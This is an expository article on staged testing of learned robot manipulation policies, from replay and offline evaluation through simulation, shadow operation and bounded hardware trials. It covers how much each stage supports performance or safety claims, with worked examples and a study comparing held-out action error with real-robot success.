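# Simulation Evidence and Bounded Hardware Evidence in the Staged Deployment of Learned Robots

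## The five stages of testing and what each leaves untested

A robot policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next action. For a conventional industrial arm, an engineer programs each step, such as moving to a point, closing the gripper and lifting. In a learned robot, the policy is a neural network, usually trained on recordings of people steering the arm through a task or through practice in a simulator. A learned policy can handle objects and arrangements that nobody programmed in advance, but it can also fail unexpectedly, and the robot may then break things or injure people.

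Developers test a policy in stages. They can run it on recordings, let it control a simulated robot, run it alongside another controller without carrying out its commands, or let it move a real robot under strict limits. Each kind of test leaves something unexamined, and researchers disagree about how much a developer may claim based on each.

One example is a robot arm with a learned policy that moves small metal parts from a bin to a tray, at a bench where a person also works. The policy receives camera images and the arm's joint positions. The arm may miss or drop a part, press too hard against the bin, or hit the worker's hand. Comparable robots are already in commercial use. *Vulcan Pick: A Robotic System for Picking Targeted Objects from Fabric Pods* evaluates a picking system on six months of data from an active warehouse, although that system also has purpose-built tools and a check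 on which items suit robotic picking.

### Why the code does not settle the behaviour

The bench arm works in a cycle, which Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) treat in *Physical AI* as the defining feature of such systems. Sensors measure the arm and the scene. The policy uses those measurements to select an action, often a short series of target positions for the gripper. A controller, usually a conventional program, computes the motor commands that should move the gripper to those targets. The arm moves, and the next camera image includes whatever the arm has changed.

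The policy's source code contains instructions for multiplying large arrays of numbers. Training set those numbers, and nobody can currently inspect them and confirm, for example, that the gripper never closes on a finger. In *AI Sandboxes*, a taxonomy of bounded test environments, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) observe that such learned models are hard to verify with methods designed for controllers that engineers can write as equations.

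Even a full understanding of the network would not settle the question, because the robot's behaviour also depends on what surrounds the network. Gao and colleagues describe how compression affected OpenVLA, a model that takes images and a written instruction and returns robot actions. At its usual numerical precision, it succeeded in 71.3% of real-robot rollouts (a rollout is one attempt at a task from start to finish). When its developers compressed the network to 4 bits per number, it succeeded in 71.9%, but at 8 bits, a milder compression, it succeeded in only 58.1%. The developers attributed the drop to the 8-bit version's slower computation, which changed how the arm interacted with its surroundings. With only eighty rollouts per version, the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but few people would have predicted a drop from the code.

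The controller also affects test results. In *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) left a set of trained policies unchanged and adjusted only the stiffness and damping with which the controller tracked their targets. Average success on three simulated task suites rose from 78.5% to 87.9%. Results also vary by chance. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, runs each policy through 1,000 fixed simulated scenarios three times with different random seeds, but its evaluation procedure cannot remove all of the variation.

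### Open loop and closed loop

A policy's actions affect its next input in a closed-loop test but not in an open-loop test. Suppose the bench policy, running on a recording, proposes a movement two centimetres too far to the left. The next frame still shows the gripper where the human demonstrator put it, so the mistake does not affect what follows. On a robot or in a simulator, the next image would show the gripper two centimetres out of place. The training data may contain no such view, so the next action may be worse.

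*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) gives a small model of this. The policy errs at each step with probability $\varepsilon$, which starts at $\varepsilon_0$ and rises by $k$ with every error, up to a ceiling of 1. On a fixed record, where errors don't feed back, the expected number of errors in $t$ steps is $\varepsilon_0 t$. If $\varepsilon_0$ and $k$ are both 5%, the policy makes between three and four errors on average over 71 steps of a fixed record. In closed loop, it takes 71 steps on average to make 19 errors, after which every action is wrong. The model allows no recovery, so it is harsher than many real tasks, where the arm can try the grasp again.

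Gao and colleagues also cite an experiment that measured this effect in a policy that saved computation by skipping parts of the image and reusing earlier results. At a high skipping rate, success on a simulated benchmark fell from 100% to 68%, and to 31% when the policy discarded the skipped parts. The experimenters' checks on individual actions did not detect either drop.

### The five stages

A result's evidence stage is the kind of test it came from. The stages differ in whether the observations are real, whether the policy's actions have consequences, whether the physical robot is involved, and whether anyone can be hurt.

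**Replay** feeds recorded sensor data or recorded actions back through the system to check that it behaves as expected. For example, an engineer might send the logged commands from a successful pick through the current software to a simulated arm and see whether the part still lands in the tray. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) describes a fault that replay can catch. Many policies output scaled numbers, which are converted into physical movements using a table of statistics from the training data. In one simulated suite, 28 of 30 recorded demonstrations replayed successfully with the right table, but none of those 28 did with any of four plausible tables from related datasets. The paper presents this as proof that the wrong table can ruin a task, but doesn't estimate how often this happens on real robots. Replay leaves the policy's own choices untested, since the actions in this experiment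 came from the demonstrations.

**Offline evaluation** assesses a policy from logged data, without new robot motion. The simplest version compares the policy's proposed action with the demonstrator's at each recorded moment. Another version estimates from a fixed log how well the policy would perform overall. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) traces this second approach to reinforcement learning, and describes offline validation as less established for robot policies than the design of robot benchmarks. The logged observations are real, but the policy's proposed actions are never executed, so this stage doesn't test how errors accumulate, how the policy recovers from them, or how it handles physical contact.

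In **simulation**, the policy moves a simulated arm and the simulator computes what the cameras would see next, so each action affects what the policy sees later. Nobody can be hurt, and trials are quick. *MANIGUARD* reports 21,000 rollouts in 1,326 hours on single graphics processors, or a little under four minutes each. But tests in simulation can miss failures that depend on anything the simulator gets wrong. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical policy that passes a large simulated test suite and then makes unsafe contact on a real robot, because the simulator idealized how the gripper yields and left out variation in timing. A world model, a learned predictor of what follows from an action, can replace the simulator but introduces errors of its own.

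**Shadow operation** runs the candidate policy on live sensor data while the incumbent controller, either software or a person, moves the robot. The system logs the candidate's actions but doesn't apply them, so the test is open-loop. At the bench, the old scripted program might keep moving parts while the new policy receives the same camera images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of mobile networks, where engineers use the same method, rates it as a more realistic test of observations and software than offline evaluation. The survey adds that shadow operation doesn't show what would have happened if the candidate's actions had been applied.

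**A bounded hardware trial** lets the policy move the physical robot within declared limits on speed, force, space, people present, duration or supervision. The bench arm might run at a quarter of its normal speed with light parts, while the worker stands behind a line and a supervisor holds a stop button. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) describes small-scale physical testing with low-cost arms in parallel cells under light on-site supervision, where operators still spend much of their time resetting the scene by hand. A bounded trial tests the policy in closed loop under real physics. It does not test conditions outside its limits, such as full speed or a hand reaching into the tray, or events too rare to appear in a few dozen attempts.

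| Stage | Are the observations real? | Do the policy's actions have consequences? | Is the physical robot involved? | Can anyone be hurt? | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Yes, if the recording came from a robot | No | Usually not | No, unless an engineer plays the recorded actions on a real arm | The policy's own choices |
| Offline evaluation | Yes, but recorded | No | No | No | Accumulating errors, recovery, contact |
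| Simulation | No | Yes, in the simulated world | No | No | Whatever the simulator misrepresents |
| Shadow operation | Yes, and live | No | Yes, under the incumbent's control | Not by the candidate's actions; the incumbent can still cause harm | The outcomes of the candidate's actions |
| Bounded hardware trial | Yes, and live | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the declared limits | Conditions outside the limits, rare events |

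### Terms that overlap

Replay and offline evaluation often use the same recordings, and authors use the terms interchangeably. *Robots That Take Initiative*, for example, describes offline evaluation as replaying a fixed record of human behaviour and scoring each robot action against it. It is useful to distinguish them by what is being tested. In replay, the engineer checks whether the software still produces an outcome already known to be right, whereas in offline evaluation the engineer judges the policy's choices.

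Confusing shadow operation with a supervised test is more dangerous. The difference is whose commands reach the motors. If the new policy's commands do, the test is not shadow operation, even if a supervisor has a hand on the stop button. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction between passive shadow mode, in which the production controller still acts, and active A/B testing, in which the new policy handles a share of the cases.

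The term "shadow mode" is also used loosely. Yang and colleagues use it for a test that applies each policy to recorded demonstrations and passes the predicted actions through a fitted model of the arm's motion. They state clearly that no predicted action reaches a robot or a simulator. But the test also involves no live data and no incumbent controller, so it is an offline evaluation. A reader who took the label at face value would wrongly assume that the test provides evidence about live sensors and timing.

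### The order is a convention

Published test sequences differ. Bista starts with offline evaluation and simulator stress tests, followed by replay on a digital twin, a virtual model kept up to date with data from a particular physical system. Shadow mode comes next, then a limited release with guardrails. Full deployment follows only after the developers have tested monitoring and the means of reverting to the old controller. Singh and colleagues go from an offline benchmark to simulation, then to software-in-the-loop testing, which connects the deployed software to a simulated world, and hardware-in-the-loop testing, which adds real devices. They end with a supervised field trial and continuous monitoring, and do not list shadow operation as a separate step. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026) uses only offline data, simulation and real-world trials.

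Some developers test on the physical robot before they test in simulation. In the robot phase of *SimEX* (2026), a system in which a coding agent improves a robot's skills, each iteration begins with a rollout on the physical robot. The system then runs the same policy in simulation, and where necessary the agent corrects the simulator until it reproduces what the robot did. The agent tries out repairs in simulation only after this step. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging when a robot is fit for deployment, calls staged evaluation "iterative rather than sequential" because physical failures should feed back into the simulated scenarios.

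The four questions still apply when the stages are rearranged, because their answers depend on the physical set-up and not on its place in a list. They can also be used to classify tests that fall outside the five stages. Singh and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot on a hardware-in-the-loop stand, where the controller and gripper are real, the warehouse is a model, and the gripper acts on a contained load inside a guarded cell. The answers give details that the label "hardware-in-the-loop" mostly omits: the observations are partly simulated, the actions have consequences, part of the robot is present, and a person who reached into the cell could be hurt. A delayed message, which would only corrupt a simulated state in a software-in-the-loop test, can reach a powered motor here.

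A later test also does not replace an earlier one. Singh and colleagues point out that engineers cannot reconstruct an unlogged software timing fault from a field trial, or determine from a simulation, however repeatable, how fast a hardware safety relay responds.

### Performance claims and safety claims

A performance claim is about how often the task succeeds, while a safety claim is about how often harm occurs. "The arm puts the part in the tray in 95 of 100 attempts" is a performance claim, and it can be true even if the arm bruised several people's hands during those attempts.

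*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sorts rollouts into four outcomes. In a safe success the part reaches the tray and nothing bad happens on the way. In an unsafe success it reaches the tray after the arm has brushed the worker's wrist. In a safe failure the arm stops short and leaves the part in the bin. In an unsafe failure it drops the part on someone's hand. The framework's main measure is the safe-success rate:

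$$\text{SSR} = \frac{\text{rollouts that complete the task with no unacceptable violation}}{\text{all rollouts}}$$

Suppose 100 rollouts at the bench produce 90 safe successes, 5 unsafe successes, 4 safe failures and 1 unsafe failure. The ordinary success rate is 95%, the safe-success rate is 90%, and 6% of rollouts involve a violation. An arm that handled no parts would have no violations but be useless, so the framework calls for reporting the component outcomes alongside the single rate.

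A policy's success rate and its number of violations can vary separately, so neither can be worked out from the other. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) compares versions of a policy trained with different limits on the energy the robot may use. One version succeeded 99.3% of the time and broke the force limit twice. Another never broke the force limit, but it succeeded only 91.3% of the time and overran its energy budget 26 times. A version trained without any energy limit succeeded every time and never broke the force limit.

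Safety claims also need more than a count of violations, because a light touch and a crushed finger each count as one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for reporting severity, the worst outcome observed, and exposure, meaning how much opportunity for harm the test contained. For example, a thousand simulated rollouts at a bench with no worker in the scene can support a success rate in that simulator, but they can't be used to estimate how often the arm would hit someone, because it had no opportunity to.

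## Three views of what may be claimed without physical trials

Almost everyone who builds learned robots eventually tests them on hardware, but they disagree about what a developer may claim before then and how much the earlier tests should count afterwards. Suppose the policy for the bench arm has moved ten thousand parts into a tray in simulation but has never handled a real part. Some researchers and companies would treat that as most of the evidence the developer needs, provided somebody has checked the simulator against a real arm. Others would say it shows only that the policy is worth testing physically. A third group would first ask what the developer means to claim, because the simulated picks are relevant to some claims about the arm and not to others.

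### Validated simulation can carry most of the evidence

The usual argument for this view is that physical trials are slow and labor-intensive. *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) makes this argument in full. It was published by World Labs, which builds generative models of 3D scenes and had acquired the robot-simulation firm SceniX a week earlier. Every physical trial occupies a robot, and between trials people have to reset the objects, recover from failures and maintain the machine. In simulation, developers can search for failures across thousands of controlled conditions, including some that would be impractical to set up on hardware. They can then discard many of the weaker versions of a policy and keep the physical robot for the most promising ones.

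World Labs also requires only that a simulation "support the same decisions as reality", so the simulated success rate needn't match the real one. Suppose two versions of the bench policy succeed 90% and 70% of the time in simulation, and 75% and 50% of the time on the real arm. Both simulated figures are too high, but a developer who relied on them would still pick the better version. The developer could not, however, tell a customer that the arm succeeds 90% of the time. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) had already argued that a simulator need only be realistic enough for its results to correlate with real performance, not an exact replica. World Labs says its own simulator meets this standard. This is a company's claim about its own technology, and it rests on one task, in which two arms hand over a cube.

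Some sources make stronger claims for world models. *WorldEval* (2025) presents them as a reliable proxy for real-world evaluation, and Runway's *accelerating robot policy evaluation*, based on early results, calls them "a practical substitute for hardware evaluation". World Labs still sees a role for hardware.

Eric Jang came to simulation from the opposite position. In *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021), written while he worked on robotics at Google, he recalls that three years earlier he had been "somewhat ideologically opposed" to doing robotics research in simulation. Real rooms get messy on their own, but a programmer has to add the mess to a simulated one. A researcher can buy a real Rubik's cube for a robot to handle, but building a simulated cube that twists properly can take weeks. It is also hard to know whether a simulator has become more realistic without running a policy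 on a real robot, so starting with the real robot seemed more practical. Jang spent three years on a project that mostly avoided simulation, and it succeeded.

He changed his mind when he considered how anyone would measure a general-purpose robot. Imagine a cooking robot that succeeds about half the time across thousands of kitchens and dishes. If its true success rate is $p$ and a team runs $N$ independent trials, the standard error of the measured rate is

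$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At a success rate of $p = 0.5$, $N = 5{,}000$ trials give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.4 points. With 300 trials, which is more than most robot experiments run, according to Jang, the interval widens to almost ±6 points. A team that improves its robot by one point at a time would therefore need thousands of physical trials to confirm each improvement. Testing on fewer tasks saves effort but hides problems. If the team only tests making banana bread, training might make the robot worse at stir-fry without anybody noticing.

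Jang also considered alternatives to simulation. Shadow operation exposes a policy to varied real scenes, but it is hard to say whether a proposed action was good if the robot never takes it. A value function is a learned estimate of how well things will go from a given situation. One learned from a policy that succeeds 70% of the time may distinguish another policy at that level from one at 30%, but it can't be relied on to recognise one at 95%. Jang concluded that realistic simulation built from real data was the best option, ideally combined with other offline measures. He expected specialists to build statistical models that predict the results of expensive real-world evaluations, but he did not conclude that those evaluations were unnecessary.

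He later became vice-president of AI at the robot company 1X. In that role, he told VentureBeat in *1x releases generative world models to train robots* that hand-built virtual copies of a scene contain errors of their own. A door model from the internet, for example, probably has a different handle spring from the door in front of the robot. 1X instead trains a world model on its robots' own sensor data, and lists choosing between versions of a policy as one of the model's uses.

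Jang's calculation correctly shows that developers can't run enough physical trials to measure a general-purpose robot precisely by that method alone, but it leaves open whether a simulator can. Running 5,000 simulated trials instead of 50 reduces the random error by a factor of ten, but doesn't reduce the error caused by giving the simulated gripper the wrong friction.

DeKort (2019), in *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!*, a magazine article published by the engineering society SAE, also objected on safety grounds to how companies were testing self-driving software on public roads. A person sat in the driver's seat, let go of the wheel and watched the car. (Despite the name, this is almost the opposite of shadow operation, since the software under test is steering.) The practice relies on the car having already learned to handle whatever may happen, and on the person reacting fast enough when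 it hasn't. DeKort called it a myth that this was the best or only way to create a fully autonomous vehicle, and argued for proper simulation, systems engineering and a matrix of the scenarios the finished vehicle must handle.

The same reasoning applies to bench tests. To find out what the arm does when a hand enters the bin mid-grasp, a physical tester has to put something in the bin. A dummy hand answers only part of the question because it doesn't flinch as a real one would. A simulator can repeat the event a thousand times with nobody near the arm. But the simulator is hardest to check for events that are too dangerous to stage, because checking it would require staging them.

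### Only physical trials are evidence of physical performance

Researchers often call real-world evaluation the gold standard. *Critical Interval MSE* explains that it tests a policy against the physical conditions the policy will eventually have to handle. The paper proposes a better way to score policies on recordings, but explicitly does not claim that this can replace robot rollouts. The method is meant to allow quicker iteration between them. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also uses the phrase "gold standard", but calls physical tests impractical for frequent use. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes real-world evaluation as the most trustworthy kind. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) grants that better simulators have somewhat narrowed the gap between simulation and reality, but says that visual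 and physical differences remain.

Three of these four papers offer a cheaper substitute for physical trials, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of hardware. But calling physical trials the gold standard only makes them the reference for checking other tests. It doesn't make the other tests worthless as evidence, and none of the four papers claims that it does.

The strict view also rests on the limits of checking a simulator against the robot. Running the same policies on both and comparing the results validates the simulator only for the policies, objects and conditions tested. Suppose the simulator has the friction of oily metal wrong, but the first five versions of the bench policy grip the parts so hard that the error doesn't affect the results. The sixth version grips lightly. It does best in simulation but drops half the parts on the real bench, and the comparisons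 with the first five versions couldn't have revealed the problem. On the strict view, then, a simulated result can suggest which policy to try and where it might fail, but any claim about the robot requires physical trials.

The groups that run shared physical tests come closest to holding this view. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) set up a network of seven academic institutions where evaluators choose their own tasks and scenes, then run two policies one after the other without knowing which is which. They regard simulation as an imperfect replica of the world and say that even simulators designed for visual and physical fidelity often support a limited range of tasks and sometimes produce results that don't match how policies perform in reality. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) let outside researchers control a fleet of ten robots over the internet.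 They call testing on real machines "indispensable" because reality always contains factors that a virtual copy can't reproduce. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue more specifically that physical validation is essential because simulated and real robots differ in sensing, calibration, dynamics and visual appearance.

The blog post *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* adds hardware factors that a simulator can easily leave out, such as noise in sensors and motors, slack in gears, and motors heating up as they run. Its author thinks such factors often matter more to the outcome than the algorithm does.

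The same groups also document how unreliable physical tests can be. Yakefu and colleagues found that the measured success rate could swing from 0% to 100%, or back, with the same model, task and props. Part of this variation came from the person who set up the scene. When a model's developers did the testing, they adjusted the objects' positions after each run in a way that looked random but favoured their model. Yakefu and colleagues now overlay a reference image on the live camera picture, and testers move the objects until the two match. Physical testing is also expensive. Nguyen and colleagues employ up to 30 full-time operators, and note that real-world studies often rely on relatively few rollouts.

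Atreya and colleagues object instead that conventional physical tests are too narrow. They compared their own rankings and those from a standard set of 17 tasks with an exhaustive evaluation of seven policies over 4,284 rollouts. The standard set's rankings agreed less well with the exhaustive evaluation. All of these rollouts took place on real robots, so physical testing alone didn't make the smaller test representative. A physical trial is direct evidence only about that trial, and applying its result to another table, or to the same table with a different person setting out the parts, is still an inference, although a smaller step than inferring from a simulator.

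The strict view is least useful for judging safety. If only physical trials count, a developer can't say anything about what happens when the worker's hand is in the bin without first running a trial in which the arm could hit the hand. Even the groups that put physical testing first take precautions. Before a new policy joins the RoboArena pool, a specially trained evaluator runs it in a few scenes, ready to intervene if it is about to damage the robot.

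### Each stage supports a different claim

In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) consider a household robot that accepts any instruction. They describe evaluating its safety through real-world testing as "unsafe by definition", as well as slow and costly. The safety case, the structured argument that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use, must therefore rest on other tests: question-and-answer benchmarks, high-fidelity simulators or world models, and statistically rigorous hardware trials. They call all of these "offline evaluation", a much broader use of the term than scoring a policy on logged data. Their objection is to open-ended trials in which people could get hurt.

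The hazards Sinha and colleagues describe require more than one kind of test. Some are physical, such as hitting a person or dropping a load, and engineers can often define them as a set of positions and forces to avoid. Others depend on what things mean. A robot shouldn't leave a blanket on a space heater or give a one-year-old an uncut blueberry, but measuring force or distance wouldn't reveal either danger. A written question can test whether the model recognises such a hazard, but Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot may produce a sensible plan and then act against it. A correct answer about the blanket is therefore evidence that the model has the relevant knowledge, but only weak evidence about where the arm will put the blanket.

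*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the July 2026 framework that treats testing as iterative, describes gaps in the evidence at every stage. Even controlled physical tests don't expose a robot to ordinary use, which begins with a small pilot deployment. Deployment records are also limited, because an absence of recorded harm may reflect cautious use or luck. The framework calls physical evaluation indispensable for behaviour that depends on the robot's body, contact or timing, and concludes that no type of evidence is sufficient by itself.

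The developer therefore has to write down how each piece of evidence supports the claim. For the bench, the claim might be that this version of the policy, on this arm, can move these parts at a quarter of normal speed while the worker stays behind a line. Replay would provide evidence that the software converts the policy's outputs into the right movements. Simulation would cover unusual arrangements of parts, shadow operation would cover keeping up with live cameras, and a bounded hardware trial would cover contact forces. If the developer later changes the gripper, they can use the written argument to see where new evidence is needed.

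Under the framework, researchers also should not pool results as if they were independent. If the simulator and the offline test use the same wrong camera calibration, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

This view is the easiest of the three to agree with, partly because it leaves the hardest decision open. A developer who follows it might combine a thousand simulated rollouts with thirty physical ones, but would have no rule for how much the simulated results should count when the two sets disagree. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical combination of large, imperfect tests with small real ones is an open part of the problem. *X2Real* (2026) describes one method, SureSim, which uses a few paired trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. SureSim estimates task performance, but a whole safety argument also involves judgements about severity and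 exposure. Without some rule for weighing the parts, a developer could assemble a long document that covers every stage without strong evidence for any of them.

### The factual questions behind the disagreement

In practice the three positions overlap. World Labs reserves hardware tests for its best policies, the builders of physical test networks accept that simulation is useful for large repeatable tests, and the staged framework requires physical trials for contact and timing. Their proponents also tend to have different claims in mind. World Labs mostly wants to know which policy is better, the network builders want to know how well policies work in real settings, and Sinha and colleagues want to know whether a robot is safe to use. Their remaining disagreement depends largely on five questions of fact.

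- Do recordings predict how a policy will behave on the robot? *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* says that offline datasets do not work, because small errors compound. *Critical Interval MSE* holds that a well-chosen error measure can at least put policies in roughly the right order. If it can, developers can reject many bad policies before any arm moves.
- Does success in simulation predict success on hardware? The case for relying on simulation depends on this more than on anything else. The answer may differ for ranking policies, estimating a success rate and finding failures, and for policies unlike those used to check the simulator.
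- What does shadow operation show? It would be very valuable if a log of unexecuted actions could reveal how the task would have ended, but Jang doubted that it could.
- What do limited physical trials show? The limits that make a trial safer may also change the behaviour under test, and a few dozen trials leave a wide margin of error.
- How far does any result extend? Nguyen and colleagues ranked policies on four types of robot, and the rankings agreed only weakly, at 0.24 on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. The tasks differed between robots as well, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the hardware. But it suggests that even a careful physical result may say little about a different arm doing a different job.

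## Can recorded data show how a policy will act on the robot?

Recordings are usually the first evidence a developer has, because training sessions produce logs of camera images, joint positions and commands. If tests on these logs predicted what the arm would do, developers could skip a large share of their physical trials.

### Replay checks the software around the policy

Replaying a logged session at its original speed catches many ordinary faults, such as software that swaps two joints or a policy that takes 150 milliseconds to compute an action when the controller needs one every 100. After an update, the developer can run the same recordings through the old and new versions and compare the commands.

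*Train Offline, Test Online* (Zhou, Dean and colleagues, 2023) includes a related check in its benchmark, which lets outside researchers test policies on a shared robot. Users first connect their policy to a stub, a dummy version of the robot's software interface, so they can fix format and library problems before using time on the real arm.

Replay can also test whether demonstrations still work at a slower rate. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) recorded people steering a five-fingered robot hand, taking 30 readings per second, but wanted to run their policies at 10. When they replayed 11 demonstrations of plugging in a network cable at both rates, the same 4 succeeded each time, which supported using the slower rate. The low success rate probably reflects both the millimetre precision the task requires and the fact that replayed commands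 don't adjust when an object sits slightly out of place.

Replay can also reproduce a known failure. Gao and colleagues describe a gripper that closes without securing a cup, possibly because the estimate of the cup's position was outdated, the grasp was unsuitable, or the command arrived late. If the log includes accurate timestamps, replay can show whether the estimate was outdated or the command was late. It can also show whether a repaired policy proposes a different grasp, but not whether that grasp would have held the cup, because the remaining frames still show the old grasp failing. For the same reason, replay can't show whether a policy would recover from its own mistakes.

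### Action error on held-out demonstrations

Offline evaluation does examine the policy's choices, usually by scoring its proposed actions on demonstrations that the developer kept out of training. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, uses the mean absolute error:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{NHJ}\sum_{n,h,j}\left|\hat a_{n,h,j} - a_{n,h,j}\right|$$

The sum covers all $N$ recorded frames $n$, all $J$ joints $j$, and all $H$ future steps $h$ that the robot would carry out before planning again. $\hat a$ is the policy's proposed position for a joint, and $a$ is the demonstrator's. Other researchers square the differences, which gives large errors more weight.

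A low average error can still mean frequent failure. Suppose the bench policy chooses an acceptable action 99% of the time and a pick takes 200 steps. If errors are independent, the chance of completing the pick without one is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

To have a 90% chance of an error-free pick, the policy could make only about one error in 1,900 steps. This calculation underestimates the chance of a successful pick where the arm can correct a small drift, and overestimates it where one error makes the next more likely.

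The timing of an error also matters. In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) disturbed the actions of a policy that closes a box in simulation, adding either a little noise throughout the task or more noise only at bottlenecks, such as aligning the lid with the box. They chose the noise levels so that the average squared error changed by about 2.5% in both cases. Over 50 matched starting scenes, the success rate fell by 4 percentage points with noise throughout and by 40 points with noise at the bottlenecks.

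Researchers have known for some years that action error can be misleading. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested every checkpoint (a version of the network saved during training) with 50 simulated rollouts. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is the training objective computed on held-out data, would have given a success rate 10% to 100% below that of the best checkpoint. A 100% drop means that the chosen policy never succeeded.

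Zhou and colleagues had a more encouraging result on a real arm that scooped and poured. As action error on 100 validation recordings fell, the amount of material the robot moved rose. A policy they had trained for too long had a higher error and did worse on the robot. But they ran only four checkpoints on the arm, all from the same type of policy. They recommend action error only as a sanity check.

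### Estimating a success rate from somebody else's log

Action error has no direct conversion into a success rate. Off-policy evaluation, a family of methods from reinforcement learning, tries to estimate one from the logs of a different controller. The classic version gives more weight to logged rollouts that the new policy would have been more likely to produce:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})}\right)R_i$$

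The log contains $n$ rollouts of $T$ steps each, and $R_i$ is 1 if rollout $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. At each step, the fraction compares how likely the new policy $\pi$ and the logged controller $\mu$ were to take action $a$ after observation $o$.

Suppose the old bench controller chose a left-hand grasp in 80 of 100 attempts and a right-hand grasp in the other 20. The left-hand grasp worked 60 times and the right-hand grasp 10 times. A new policy would choose each grasp half the time, so each left-hand attempt gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each right-hand attempt gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Without running the new policy on the robot, the developer can estimate its success rate as (60 × 0.625 + 10 × 2.5)/100 = 62.5%. This estimate is correct if the left-hand grasp still works 75% of the time and the right-hand grasp 50%.

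The method breaks down over many steps because the ratios multiply. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old controller to take each action in a rollout, the weight after 50 steps is

$$1.2^{50} \approx 9{,}100$$

At ten actions a second, 50 steps take five seconds. In a log of 1,000 rollouts, a single success with a weight of about 9,100 would add 9.1 to an estimate that should lie between 0 and 1. A rollout with a ratio of 0.8 at every step would add almost nothing. Researchers can rescale the weights to add up to one, which keeps the estimate within range, but a few rollouts may still determine nearly all of it.

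A longer log reduces this problem but can't show the outcomes of actions the old controller never took. If the old controller had used only the left-hand grasp, with 75 successes in 100 attempts, every weight would be 0.5 and the formula would return 37.5%, which counts every right-hand grasp as a failure. The true rate could be anywhere from 37.5% to 87.5%, depending on how well the right-hand grasp works. Simulators learned from logs have a similar gap. Robot logs often cover few actions, because a scripted controller may always do the same thing in the same situation. When a person steers the arm, the developer also has to estimate how likely that person was to choose each action.

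*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) treated evaluation as a classification problem to avoid these weights. Its main test used old data from real robots to score policies that had learned grasping entirely in simulation. The paper reports that its scores outperformed several alternatives, and Cowling describes them as predicting relative performance. That helps a developer choose between policies, but finding out whether the arm succeeds 60% or 90% of the time would still require another test.

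### Cowling's comparison with 930 physical rollouts

Cowling's October 2026 study directly tests whether held-out error predicts success on a real arm. In the task, which is similar to the bench example, a low-cost arm picks up a green ball from between two red ones and drops it in a basket. The models and rollouts come from Cowling's earlier study, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which set aside 25 demonstrations for this purpose before training.

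The comparison covers four policy families. ACT predicts a sequence of 100 actions directly. Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of actions. SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ also generate actions from noise, but build on models already trained on large datasets. Cowling trained each family on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, scored 82 checkpoints on the held-out recordings, and compared the scores with the results of 930 physical rollouts.

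Within each family, lower error went with higher success. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1, and a perfect error measure would score −1. Diffusion Policy appears twice because Cowling also trained it on "trimmed" recordings, which leave out the idle moments before the demonstrator started to move.

| Policy | Error against success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations |
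|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

More demonstrations lowered the error and raised the success rate, so the two were correlated. But the error added nothing to what a developer already knows from the number of demonstrations. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, no correlation between error and success rate differed reliably from zero. This part of the test was not very sensitive, because most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, which leaves an uncertainty of about ±15 percentage points in each success rate.

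Across families, with 200 demonstrations, policies with lower errors tended to do worse on the robot (the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90). Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study and succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. The correlation is based on only five rows, and chance alone would produce one at least that high about 1 time in 24. The error comparison also favours Diffusion Policy, because Cowling scored it over 24 future steps and ACT over 100, and errors grow with distance into the future.

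SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ allow a fairer comparison, since Cowling scored both over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 73%.

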